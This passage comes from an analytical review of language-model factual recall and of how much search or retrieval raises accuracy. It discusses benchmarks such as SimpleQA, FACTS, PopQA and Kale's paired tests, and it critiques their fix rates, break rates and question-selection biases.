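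It isn't obvious why thinking should help with a fact that takes no reasoning, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations:

- Thinking makes answers more varied, so one of eight attempts is more likely to be right by luck.
- Thinking lets the model infer the answer from other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.
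- Thinking brings up related material, which helps the model retrieve the stored fact.

Thinking made correct answers more consistent in the Gemini and GPT-5 models. More variety should produce more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones, so it can't be the main cause of the benefit. The Gemma models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step, became more erratic, so the benefit may depend on training and not just on writing more text before the answer.

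It is harder to tell whether thinking helps a model retrieve a fact or infer it. The researchers favour retrieval because thinking helps mainly with encoded facts and because the facts need no chain of reasoning. But they acknowledge that a model that hasn't encoded a fact probably also lacks the related facts from which it could infer the answer. So either explanation could account for why thinking helps mainly with encoded facts.

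Reasoning effort had mixed effects in *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026), which asked models to list everything they knew about a subject. More effort barely changed the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it raised the share of reference facts that Claude Opus 4.6 listed from 17.2% to 30.6%. Much of that gain came from Claude answering more often. It returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort.

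### Newer measures of rarity

Giordano and Razniewski also grouped subjects by the number of statements about them in Wikidata. GPT-5.4 listed 24.2% of the reference facts for the least popular group, 28.5% for the middle group and 38.7% for the most popular 5% of subjects. The figures for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, were 26.4%, 27.7% and 36.2%. For both models, most of the difference was between the middle group and the most popular group.

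These figures measure the facts a model lists about a subject, not what it can answer when asked directly. The prompt told models that popular subjects might have 50 to 100 or more facts, and less popular ones as few as 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would list fewer facts about obscure subjects even if it knew more. In a separate experiment that changed only those numbers, GPT-5.4's recall ranged from 20.7% to 27.4%. The rise with popularity is probably real, but some of it may come from the instructions.

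Wikipedia page views can be a poor measure of how often rare entities appear in training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* compares page views with the number of mentions in 7.4 trillion tokens of public training text. The rank correlation averaged 0.755 across all 2,000 entities but only 0.101 among the rarest 1,000, and it was close to zero for people and places in that group.

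Both figures depend on the sample, which includes only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. Omitting the middle raises the overall correlation and leaves little variation within the rare group. Page views still separate famous subjects from obscure ones, so WikiProfile's comparison of the top and bottom fifths is reasonable. Calderon and colleagues expect a more direct measure of exposure to strengthen the trends they found, which makes sense because putting subjects in the wrong group shrinks the differences between the groups.

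*LMEnt* (2025) tracks which facts models learn and forget during training, and finds that even an accurate count of mentions doesn't fully predict the outcome. When a fact first appears in training and how the text refers to its subject may also matter.

Sources sometimes disagree about rare facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictory pairs among web documents that a quality filter had rejected. One page gave Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gave August 27. They kept a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere supported both answers, which left 1,094 questions in a test called ElephantBench. They asked 32 models the questions without search and checked whether each response gave both accounts, one, or neither. A response that included a wrong answer counted as a failure.

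| Model | Both accounts | One account | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion weights | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

On ElephantBench, the best models almost always gave at least one accepted answer, while GPT-4 scored 19% on the tail questions of 2023. But the two tests are very different. ElephantBench gives partial credit for either of two answers, its subjects include people as famous as Mother Teresa, and an authoritative public page supports every answer. A low failure rate on these questions doesn't show that models know facts that appear in only a few documents.

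Pan and colleagues counted the documents in their corpus that supported each account and fitted a regression to all the results. An increase of one standard deviation in support for the more common account was associated with 10 points fewer failures to recall either account. Whether models gave both accounts depended mainly on support for the less common one, where an increase of one standard deviation was associated with 15 points more complete answers. These are only associations, because the counts come from a public corpus and not from the data used to train each model.

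A model may give an incomplete answer even when it knows the missing account. People who ask for a birth date usually want one date, and a model that knows two may leave out one it considers a mistake. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, which suggests that the model had many of the missing accounts in its weights. Reasoning sometimes made answers less complete, because the model settled on one account as the consensus and dropped the other. Even when Pan and colleagues took the best response to each question from any of the 32 models, 206 questions still lacked a complete answer.

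### Whether recall or storage is the limit

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, their August 2026 summary of the WikiProfile work for Google Research, Calderon and Yona argued that future gains in factual accuracy may come less from larger models or more data than from better use of what models already store. The evidence for this is good for the facts in WikiProfile.

Other methods also find knowledge that models fail to express. *LUMOS* (2026) tested models from the open OLMo 2 family on entities that appeared only once in their training text. On questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, accuracy ranged from 54% for the 7-billion-weight model to 68% for the 32-billion-weight model. Some of the margin over guessing could come from ruling out implausible options, but the researchers also found more knowledge in the models' internal states than in their answers. *On the Tip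 of the Tongue* describes a 2025 study in which Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that a model ranked above the incorrect ones but failed to generate even after many attempts.

Models may be less accurate on rare facts because they need to see a fact expressed in several ways. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments with invented facts in which models could recall a fact later only if the training text had stated it in several sentence patterns, not just repeated it in one. The paper reports similar results from its own experiments. A rare fact usually appears in few wordings, so a model could store it and still be unable to retrieve it. A database code that appears only in identical copies of one table would be an extreme case.

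The case for recall as the main limit is weaker for facts rarer than those in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models had probably encoded, so that they could measure encoding even in small models. All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, and developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a fact from a page with few views may have had far more exposure than an entry in a specialised database. Calderon and colleagues also used a search engine to confirm that each question had a single answer, which removed facts that are poorly or inconsistently documented online. The finding that models had encoded 95% to 98% of these facts therefore can't be applied to the long tail as a whole.

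*Predictable Confabulations* gives the opposite explanation for errors on scholarly references, attributing them to limited storage. But it measures what models recall, so its S-shaped curve could look the same if they had stored many of the references and couldn't retrieve them. The disagreement may also come from the difference in material, because an obscure citation probably appears in fewer places than a fact in the first paragraph of a Wikipedia article.

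Storage clearly limits small models, since Gemma 3 27B had not encoded almost a quarter of even these well-documented facts. For the largest models, it is still unknown how quickly the share of facts they encode falls as facts become rarer than anything in Wikipedia. The WikiProfile method could help answer this because it writes questions automatically and could work from other collections of documents. Profiling one leading model on all 2,150 facts cost about $500.

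## The same questions asked with and without search

Frequency studies can show which facts a model fails to recall, but not how many of those failures search would fix. Paired tests measure the gain from search, but its size depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose and what else they change between the two runs.

### Facts from before the training cutoff

Kale, who studied when models choose to search, also asked GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 783 questions with and without search in November 2025. Each question explicitly refers to a time and asks about a fact from before May 2024, which both models could have learned in training. One asks for the last year in which the Dodgers played the Yankees in the World Series before October 2, 2008 (1981). Another asks who was president of India's Constituent Assembly between June 1947 and December 3, 1948 (Rajendra Prasad).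 Kale checked by hand that the answer to every question appeared in the first one or two Google results, so the facts are easy to find but not necessarily rare.

In the search-enabled run, each model could search up to twice but didn't have to search. Kale counted an answer as right only if it exactly matched one of a list of acceptable wordings.

With search, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 52.3% to 84.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 41.4% to 74.7%, gains of 32 and 33 points. The models still missed 15% and 25% of the questions, even though a person who typed the same questions into Google would have found the answer near the top every time.

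### Fixes and breaks

The gain is a net figure, because search also turns some right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right without search. Search corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers (the fix rate) and spoils a share *b* of its right ones (the break rate). Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so search adds (1 − *a*)*f* right answers and removes *ab*:

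gain = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

The right-hand side equals *f* − *a*(*f* + *b*), so for fixed rates the gain falls in a straight line as the model remembers more. It reaches zero at

*a* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

Above this break-even point, searching on every question lowers accuracy.

Kale counted how answers changed between the two runs, which gives both rates. The counts cover only the questions where the model chose to search.

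| | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions searched, out of 783 | 681 | 607 |
| Wrong answers that search fixed | 295 of 438 | 246 of 363 |
| Fix rate | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers that search broke | 33 of 243 | 26 of 244 |
| Break rate | 13.6% | 10.7% |
| Gain on these questions | 38.5 points | 36.2 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 83% | 86% |

The two models fixed wrong answers at nearly the same rate. When a model answered wrongly after a search, it had answered the same question correctly from memory almost a fifth of the time (33 of 176 wrong answers for GPT-5-mini and 26 of 143 for Haiku).

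If search fixed wrong answers and broke right ones at GPT-5-mini's rates, a model that recalls half the answers would gain 27 points from search. One that recalls 80% would gain less than 3, and one that recalls 90% would lose more than 5. This assumes that the rates don't depend on how much the model remembers, but they probably do. If a model recalls 90% of the answers, the facts are probably well known and easy to find, so search would probably fix more and break less. Each break-even figure also has a sampling error of 4 or 5 points either way, so the gap between 83% and 86% is within the error.

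The break-even point hardly matters for identifiers. The models that Lu and colleagues tested recalled fewer than 1% of the metabolite codes, so search could turn almost no right answers into wrong ones, and the gain in accuracy is roughly the share of wrong answers that search corrects.

### Problems with the counts

The break-even point matters most for questions that a model usually gets right from memory, but the model may not have searched on those questions. Forcing a search on every question could produce a different break rate.

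GPT-5-mini's counts also contradict its headline scores. It got 243 of the 681 searched questions right without search. Even if it had also got the other 102 right, its closed-book accuracy would have been 44%, not 52.3%. Likewise, its accuracy with search would have been at most 77.5%, not 84.6%. Search added a net 262 right answers, or 33.5 points over the full 783 questions. This is close to the 32.3-point gain in the headline scores, so the gain is more reliable than the closed-book accuracy.

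Haiku's figures are possible but strange. Its headline scores imply about 324 right answers without search and 585 with search available, a gain of 261. Only 220 of those came from questions on which it searched. The other 41 came from the 176 questions on which it never searched, where its right answers rose from about 80 to 121. So at least 41 of the 96 wrong answers in that group, or 43%, became right without a search.

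The difference in prompts may explain this. In the closed-book run, Kale asked for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and told the models to rely on their knowledge and not to fabricate. In the search-enabled run, Kale asked for plain text and gave no such warning. A model that receives the warning may decline more often, and exact matching counts a declined question as wrong. Whatever the cause, about 5 of Haiku's 33 points came from something other than search.

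Some answers might also change if the model answered again. Kale set the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) to zero, which reduces such changes, but ran no second closed-book test to count the changes that remained. If the model's overall accuracy stays the same, random changes cancel out in the gain because as many answers turn right as turn wrong, but they inflate both the fix rate and the break rate.

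For example, suppose that 5% of GPT-5-mini's right answers on the searched questions would turn wrong in a second closed-book run. Then 2.8% of the wrong answers would have to turn right for accuracy to stay the same. Subtracting these random changes leaves a fix rate of 64.6% and a break rate of 8.6%, and raises the break-even point from 83% to 88%. A few random changes move the break-even point a good deal because so few answers broke.

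Kale's cost figures also need correcting. Kale reports search fees of 3.4 cents per corrected answer for GPT-5-mini and 2.2 cents for Haiku, and recommends Haiku as the more economical. But dividing the total fees by the number of corrected answers gives about 3 cents for both.

### Searching only when unsure

The break-even point also suggests that, on any single question, a model should search only when its remembered answer has less than about an 85% chance of being right. The model can't observe that chance directly, but it can output a confidence estimate.

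Kale simulated such a rule using the confidence that each model had stated in the closed-book run. If that confidence fell below a threshold, the simulation used the search-enabled answer. Otherwise, it kept the remembered answer. Accuracy peaked well before the threshold was high enough to send every question to search, and it was consistently higher than when the same number of searches went to randomly chosen questions. This fits the finding that search turned right answers into wrong ones slightly more often when the model had been confident.

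Stated confidence is still only a partial guide to when a search would help. An ideal rule, which searches only when a search would correct an error, did clearly better in the simulation. Kale also chose the best threshold on the same questions used to measure its benefit, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do a little worse.

### Facts that changed after the cutoff

On the 288 questions about recent changes, GPT-5-mini got 68.4% right with search and Haiku got 60.8%. These scores are 16 and 14 points lower than on the older facts.

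Search appears to have made up for missing knowledge at least about as often on changed facts as on older ones. Kale chose facts that had changed after both models' cutoffs, so memory should supply almost no right answers. With *a* at zero in the formula, the fix rate equals accuracy on the searched questions, which was about 78% for GPT-5-mini (252 questions) and about 67% for Haiku (262 questions). On the older facts, the fix rates were 67% and 68%. Overall accuracy was lower on the changed facts mainly because the models had almost no remembered answers to add to the ones they found.

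Failing to search also accounted for 36 of GPT-5-mini's 91 wrong answers on changed facts and 26 of Haiku's 113.

The older facts that a model got wrong from memory are probably the more obscure ones, which weakens this comparison. Kale describes the changed facts as well documented, but some of them are obscure too, such as the name of South Sudan's finance minister.

### A second search

Accuracy was lower when a model searched twice than when it searched once. On the older facts, accuracy was about the same with no search and with one, then dropped with two. On the changed facts, the drop from one search to two was modest for GPT-5-mini and steep for Haiku, although Haiku searched twice on only 8 of those questions. Kale concludes that models struggle to recover when their first query fails, and recommends allowing only one search for simple factual questions.

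The conclusion is plausible, but the recommendation doesn't follow from this evidence. A model usually searches again because the first results didn't settle the question, so the questions with two searches were already harder. Without the second search, accuracy on them might have been even lower. To find out, a researcher would have to allow one search on some randomly chosen questions and two on the others.

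The number of searches also predicts accuracy poorly across models. In Cheng and colleagues' search test, each of the 15 models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, at 84%, and averaged 3.4 searches. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged the same number but answered only 60% correctly.

### Confidence after a search

In both runs, Kale asked the models to state their confidence and reported two measures of calibration. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better on both measures, and zero is perfect.

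| | Calibration error, no search | Calibration error, with search | Brier score, no search | Brier score, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Calibration is worse with search in all four comparisons. Kale interprets this as overconfidence and theorizes that web access raises a model's stated confidence whether or not the search answers the question.

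Overconfidence can't fully explain these scores, though. A model that gets 84.6% right and always gives 100% confidence would have a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.154. GPT-5-mini's reported values are about twice that, so it would also have had to assign low confidence to many right answers. Haiku's Brier score of 0.33 is also higher than the 0.253 it would get by always giving 100% confidence. Either the models became overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others, or the figures contain an error.

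Both possibilities are reasons not to use the confidence a model states after a search to decide which answers to check. In this study, confidence stated before the search was more informative.

### SimpleQA and the choice of questions

Most paired scores from AI companies use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions built by OpenAI (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Paid writers produced questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* (KVOS-TV). A second person answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and drew on at least two different websites.

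Each writer also saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to discard the question unless at least one answer was wrong. So the questions are hard to answer from memory, but every one had an answer on the web, and about 3,500 had Wikipedia as one of their sources. This difficulty and the availability of answers online both make the gain from search look large.

A filter of this kind can more than double the gain calculated with the formula. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right without search, and that search fixes 80% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones. The gain is 20.5 points. Now suppose the researchers keep the same model and search tool but discard 500 of the questions that the model reliably gets right. Without search, the model gets 200 of the remaining 500 right, or 40%, and the gain is 46 points.

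Wei and colleagues checked whether their filter had produced questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were also hard for other companies' models. This makes the test fairer for comparing models, but it also means the filter raises the apparent gain from search for all of them.

The filter may also affect calibration. When Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a confidence percentage, the models consistently overstated their confidence, even without search. Discarding the questions that models reliably get right leaves a larger share on which they are confident and wrong. Kale didn't filter questions this way and found fairly small calibration errors without search.

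Haas and colleagues made SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, to correct other faults in the original SimpleQA, which included 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and checked answers against conflicting sources. They also allowed a margin of about 1% or 5% on measured quantities, but small counts and specific identifiers still need an exact match.

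Haas and colleagues deliberately kept the questions difficult. When several questions shared a source, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Correcting the answer key and adding the margins raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0 to 58.4. They then cut the set from 1,073 questions to 1,000 by discarding ones that all the leading models got right, and the score fell to 55.6.

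Another step may favour search. Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages, out of respect for the publishers. A search tool might also have trouble reading such sites, so the remaining answers may be easier to find than those in the original set.

Haas and colleagues report that models with tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, and they recommend using the test only to measure memory. Comparing a model's scores on it with and without search would mostly measure how far the model's closed-book score is from 100%.

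The gain from search depends partly on how often a model declines to answer. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% of the questions right and Claude Opus 4 got 19.2%. They were almost equally accurate on the questions they attempted, at 55.9% and 54.1%, but Claude declined 64.5% of the questions and Gemini 1.1%. If both scored close to 100% with search, Claude would gain about 80 points and Gemini about 45.

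Paired tests could remove most of this effect by telling the model to guess in both runs, with an instruction like the one Epoch AI adopted. Without that instruction, even two versions of one model are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, so it could appear to gain less from search than Mythos 5 even if it had memorized no more facts.

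### Scores from OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in 2025. Its SimpleQA scores with and without search appear in two system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 got 54% of the questions right and 46% wrong without the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three weeks earlier, reports that o3 got 95.4% right with browsing, about 41 points more, and 4.6% wrong.

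OpenAI doesn't report how individual answers changed, but the totals imply that browsing fixed at least 90% of the wrong answers, even if it broke no right ones. It can have broken at most 8.5% of the right answers, even if it fixed every wrong one. GPT-5-mini fixed 67% of its wrong answers in Kale's test, and Kale's limit of two searches and exact-match grading probably explain part of the difference.

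The two o3 scores may not come from exactly the same model. OpenAI notes that its comparisons use the latest version of each live model, so results can differ from those it published earlier. For example, GPT-4o got 38.2% on SimpleQA in the 2024 paper and 44% in the GPT-5 card.

A score of 95.4% is close to the highest a model could reach, because the answer key has errors. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions and traced 2.8% of the answers to real faults in the data. For example, one question asks when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, but history.com and Wikipedia give different dates.

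ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks, scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, 4 points below o3 with browsing. OpenAI's staff checked the answers by hand and found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key, including places where Wikipedia may be wrong. So when a model's answer is marked right without search but wrong with it, the answer found with search may sometimes be the correct one.

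OpenAI also tested longer answers with browsing on and off. It used prompts from two public tests that ask for detailed accounts of a subject, such as a biography, and had o3 check each factual claim. gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 in both settings. On SimpleQA without the web, the two models were nearly equal, with gpt-5-thinking answering 55% of questions correctly and o3 54%. So gpt-5-thinking's advantage in long answers probably didn't come from knowing many more facts or from browsing alone. A model can leave a detail it is unsure of out of a biography, but not when a question asks for exactly that detail.

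All these scores come from models released by mid-2025, and the possible gain from search on SimpleQA shrinks as models remember more. A model that recalls 80% of the answers can gain at most 20 points, and fewer because the answer key contains errors. So a small gain for a strong model on this test would not mean that search had become less useful for facts the model doesn't know.

### Why the FACTS scores cannot be subtracted

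Subtracting a model's closed-book score on Cheng and colleagues' FACTS Leaderboard from its search score gives very uneven results.

| Model | FACTS Parametric (closed-book) | FACTS Search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 21.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 51.9 |

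The results in the table are uneven partly because of how Cheng and colleagues selected the two sets of questions. A reader who ignored this selection would conclude that search is almost useless to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions, each about a single fact that Wikipedia supports, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users are interested in, chose the less common topics, and kept only questions that five open models all got wrong without search, which lowers closed-book scores.

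FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right without search. For 596 of the remaining questions, the writers or an automatic filter had also checked that a Gemini model failed even with search, which lowers the search scores too. The difference between the two tests' scores therefore reflects both the effect of the search tool and the difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

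The filter also prevents a fair paired comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Search. Only questions the model missed without search were kept, so its closed-book score in the filtering run is zero, and all of the 60% it later scored with search would count as gain. The model would probably have answered some of those questions correctly on a second attempt without search.

The paper also gives two scores for Claude 4.5 Sonnet with search, 74.5% in the main table and 69.8% in the detailed table. The lower score is more likely to be right because it is consistent with the share of questions the model declined and its accuracy on the rest.

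Cheng and colleagues report one result that is closer to a paired test. They made 932 of the questions in FACTS Search by replacing a name with a description, for example by asking for the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse instead of John Lennon's. On these questions, the Gemini models available at the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a gain of 8 points. If search turned no right answers wrong, it corrected just 11% of the wrong ones. Even with GPT-5-mini's break rate from Kale's test, it would have corrected only about 17%.

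One of these questions asks in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted orphan drug designation, a status for treatments of rare diseases, to the drug with DrugBank ID DB11978. A model has to identify the drug from its ID before it can look up the date. If it identifies the wrong drug, even a good search for the date will return the wrong month.

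## How the gain from search changes with rarity, recency and misleading pages

Rare subjects, recent events and misleading pages affect the gain from search differently. They can change how much a model remembers, how many wrong answers search corrects, or how many right answers it makes wrong. Instead of live web search, many studies of these effects use retrieval, in which software picks passages from a fixed collection, often Wikipedia, and adds them to the model's prompt.

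### Popular and rare subjects in PopQA

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that retrieval helps most on rare subjects and can hurt on popular ones. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions, by drawing facts at random from Wikidata across 16 kinds of relation and putting each into a template such as "Who was the director of ...?" They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. They then tested ten models with and without the one Wikipedia paragraph that best matched each question.

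Without retrieval, larger models did better than smaller ones mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights got 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest model in the study, got 19%. A model with only 2.7 billion weights did better on these questions with a retrieved paragraph than davinci-003 did from memory. On popular subjects, davinci-003 did at least as well from memory as with retrieval.

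The table shows how retrieval changed davinci-003's answers and how often the paragraph contained the right answer.

| Result for davinci-003 | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong from memory, right with retrieval | 17% | 88% |
| Right from memory, wrong with retrieval | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

Retrieval corrected 17 of every 66 wrong answers (26%) and made 10 of every 34 right ones wrong (29%). At those rates the break-even accuracy is 47%, compared with more than 80% for the models in Kale's test. The effect depended mostly on whether the retrieved paragraph contained the answer. When it did, retrieval corrected about 74% of the wrong answers and made 7% of the right ones wrong. When it didn't, those rates were 4% and 68%. On popular subjects, davinci-003 had more right answers that a bad paragraph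 could make wrong.

Mallen and colleagues used this pattern to propose adaptive retrieval, which retrieves only when the subject's popularity is below a threshold. They set a threshold for each relation, because popularity predicts accuracy well for film directors but not for countries, which a model can often guess from a name. They chose each threshold to give the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. The best version answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, 5.3 points more than the best system without a threshold. It combined retrieved paragraphs with background passages that davinci-003 wrote from memory. With a keyword-based retriever, davinci-003 used retrieval for only 40% of the questions, while the small models used it for nearly all.

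### Thresholds for current models

Current models still recall popular facts better than rare ones, but they remember more of both than older models did. Mallen and colleagues expected that larger models would not push the threshold, the popularity below which a model should search, far into the long tail. However, in Calderon and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages. Search has improved too, because a model can now query the web several times instead of relying on one paragraph. Better memory lowers the threshold, while better search raises it by helping on more questions. A threshold measured in 2022 therefore doesn't apply to current models, even if the general pattern still holds.

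Popularity is also an awkward trigger for retrieval, since a system has to identify the subject of each question, and a famous person can be the subject of an obscure fact. Most newer methods use the model's uncertainty, for example how widely it spreads its probability over possible next words. In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), such triggers beat more elaborate systems on single-step questions and matched them on multi-step ones. They also beat retrieving every time, while averaging fewer than one retrieval per question. *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) describes a comparison of 35 methods in which simple uncertainty estimates often did as well as complex pipelines.

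The pattern in PopQA also appears when questions are compared by the model's uncertainty instead of by popularity. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), retrieval lowered accuracy where the model was confident, and its benefit grew steadily as uncertainty rose. At the same level of uncertainty, more accurate retrievers gave larger benefits. One weakness of using uncertainty to decide when to search is that standard measures may not rise when the retrieved evidence contradicts the model's answer, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

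Retrieval may not help very small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models with 360 million to 8 billion weights. One with 7 billion weights answered 18.5% of the questions correctly from memory. Ordinary retrieval corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers but turned 51.2% of its right answers wrong, a net loss of about 3 percentage points. Even a passage guaranteed to contain the answer corrected only 14.6% of the wrong answers and turned 41.6% of the right ones wrong, a net gain of 4.2 points.

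Exact-match scoring probably exaggerates this. Pandey counted a right answer inside a longer sentence as wrong, and looser scoring raised the 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching distorts the break rate most, because an answer counts as known only if the model phrased it exactly as the answer key does. Mallen and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right answer, which may be one reason their small models gained so much.

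### Rare entities in five languages

Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig (2026), in *Think Before You Link*, studied entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the database entry it refers to. This is closer to identifier mapping than PopQA is, because the answer must identify a single record by giving the exact title of an English Wikipedia article. Each item pairs a picture with a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese. For example, one Japanese passage mentions only a "cruise ship", and the picture shows the name *Diamond Princess* on the hull.

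Pengpun and colleagues used 15 measures of rarity, including page views, the number of statements in Wikidata and the number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article. For each measure, they called the lowest 5% of entities rare. These groups shared only 37% of their members on average, so a study that uses only page views misses many entities that are rare by other measures.

They then ran open models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. The table shows the gain from search, in points, for two versions of a model with 8 billion weights, one trained to think before answering and one not. Semantic search matches the meaning of a query, and keyword search matches its words.

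| Model and search method | All items | Fewest language editions | Fewest Wikidata statements | Fewest Wikipedia categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, semantic search | +3.8 | +18.8 | +16.6 | +8.6 |
| Thinking, keyword search | +1.7 | +12.2 | +12.1 | +2.0 |
| No thinking, keyword search | −4.9 | +12.6 | +10.1 | +0.4 |

The last row has the same pattern as PopQA. The model without thinking lost accuracy overall but gained on rare entities, where it had few right answers to lose. It typically made more than three searches per item with no reasoning in between, and when it searched many times, it often repeated queries word for word. The thinking model searched less and refined its queries more often. Pengpun and colleagues forced every model to search at least once, so some of the overall loss may come from searches that a model would otherwise have skipped.

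The gain from search was five times as large on the entities with the fewest language editions as on all items, mainly because there were more wrong answers to fix. Without search, the thinking model got about 45% of those entities right, compared with 84% of all items. As a share of the model's wrong answers, the net gain differed much less, at 34% on the rare entities and 24% on all items.

Thinking without search made no significant difference on rare entities. Thinking did help in Calderon and colleagues' test, but the large models there had already stored most of the facts, and a model with 8 billion weights has probably not stored most of them.

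This design varies search, thinking and model size on the same items, so it shows their effects directly. The researchers don't control rarity, and rare entities may also have more ambiguous names or less informative pictures.

### Recent facts

Questions about events after a model's training come close to testing search alone. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. They drew the facts from databases of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out widely reported events. Three people tried to answer each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

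All 11 models scored below 2% closed-book. With search tools, their accuracy ranged from 28.0% (MiniMax M2.5) to 43.2% (GPT-5.4).

Models do much better from memory on older search tests. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that take a lot of browsing to answer, and BrowseComp-ZH is a similar set in Chinese. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions and Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of the Chinese ones in at least one of four attempts. Four attempts leave room for lucky guesses, and some answers may have leaked into training data. Still, a test can't measure search very well if a model can answer about half the questions without searching. Tools added 28.5 points for MiniMax M2.5 on BrowseComp and 49.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which answered only 20.4% without them.

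With search, models scored 14 to 36 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp. LiveBrowseComp's recent questions weren't harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions in about the same time. The models therefore probably scored lower because they could rely less on memory. But the researchers chose questions that were both recent and obscure, so the results can't show how much each contributed.

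*LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) compares older and newer facts collected by the same automated procedure, which finds entries that changed between two copies of Wikidata and turns them into questions, such as which country will host ICLR 2026. One batch covers changes in late 2021, which the models could have learned in training, and the other covers changes between May and August 2025, which they could not. Each batch has 300 questions at three levels of difficulty.

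The table gives average accuracy without and with standard retrieval. The last two columns give limits on the fix rate. The lower limit assumes that retrieval broke no right answers, and the upper limit assumes that it broke all of them.

| Model | 2021 facts | 2025 facts | Fix rate, 2021 (at least) | Fix rate, 2025 (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 17.0% → 26.7% | 3.3% → 13.2% | 12% | 14% |
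| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11.7% → 36.3% | 2.8% → 16.1% | 28% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16.0% → 40.3% | 6.1% → 22.4% | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 20.9% → 52.8% | 7.0% → 26.6% | 40% | 29% |

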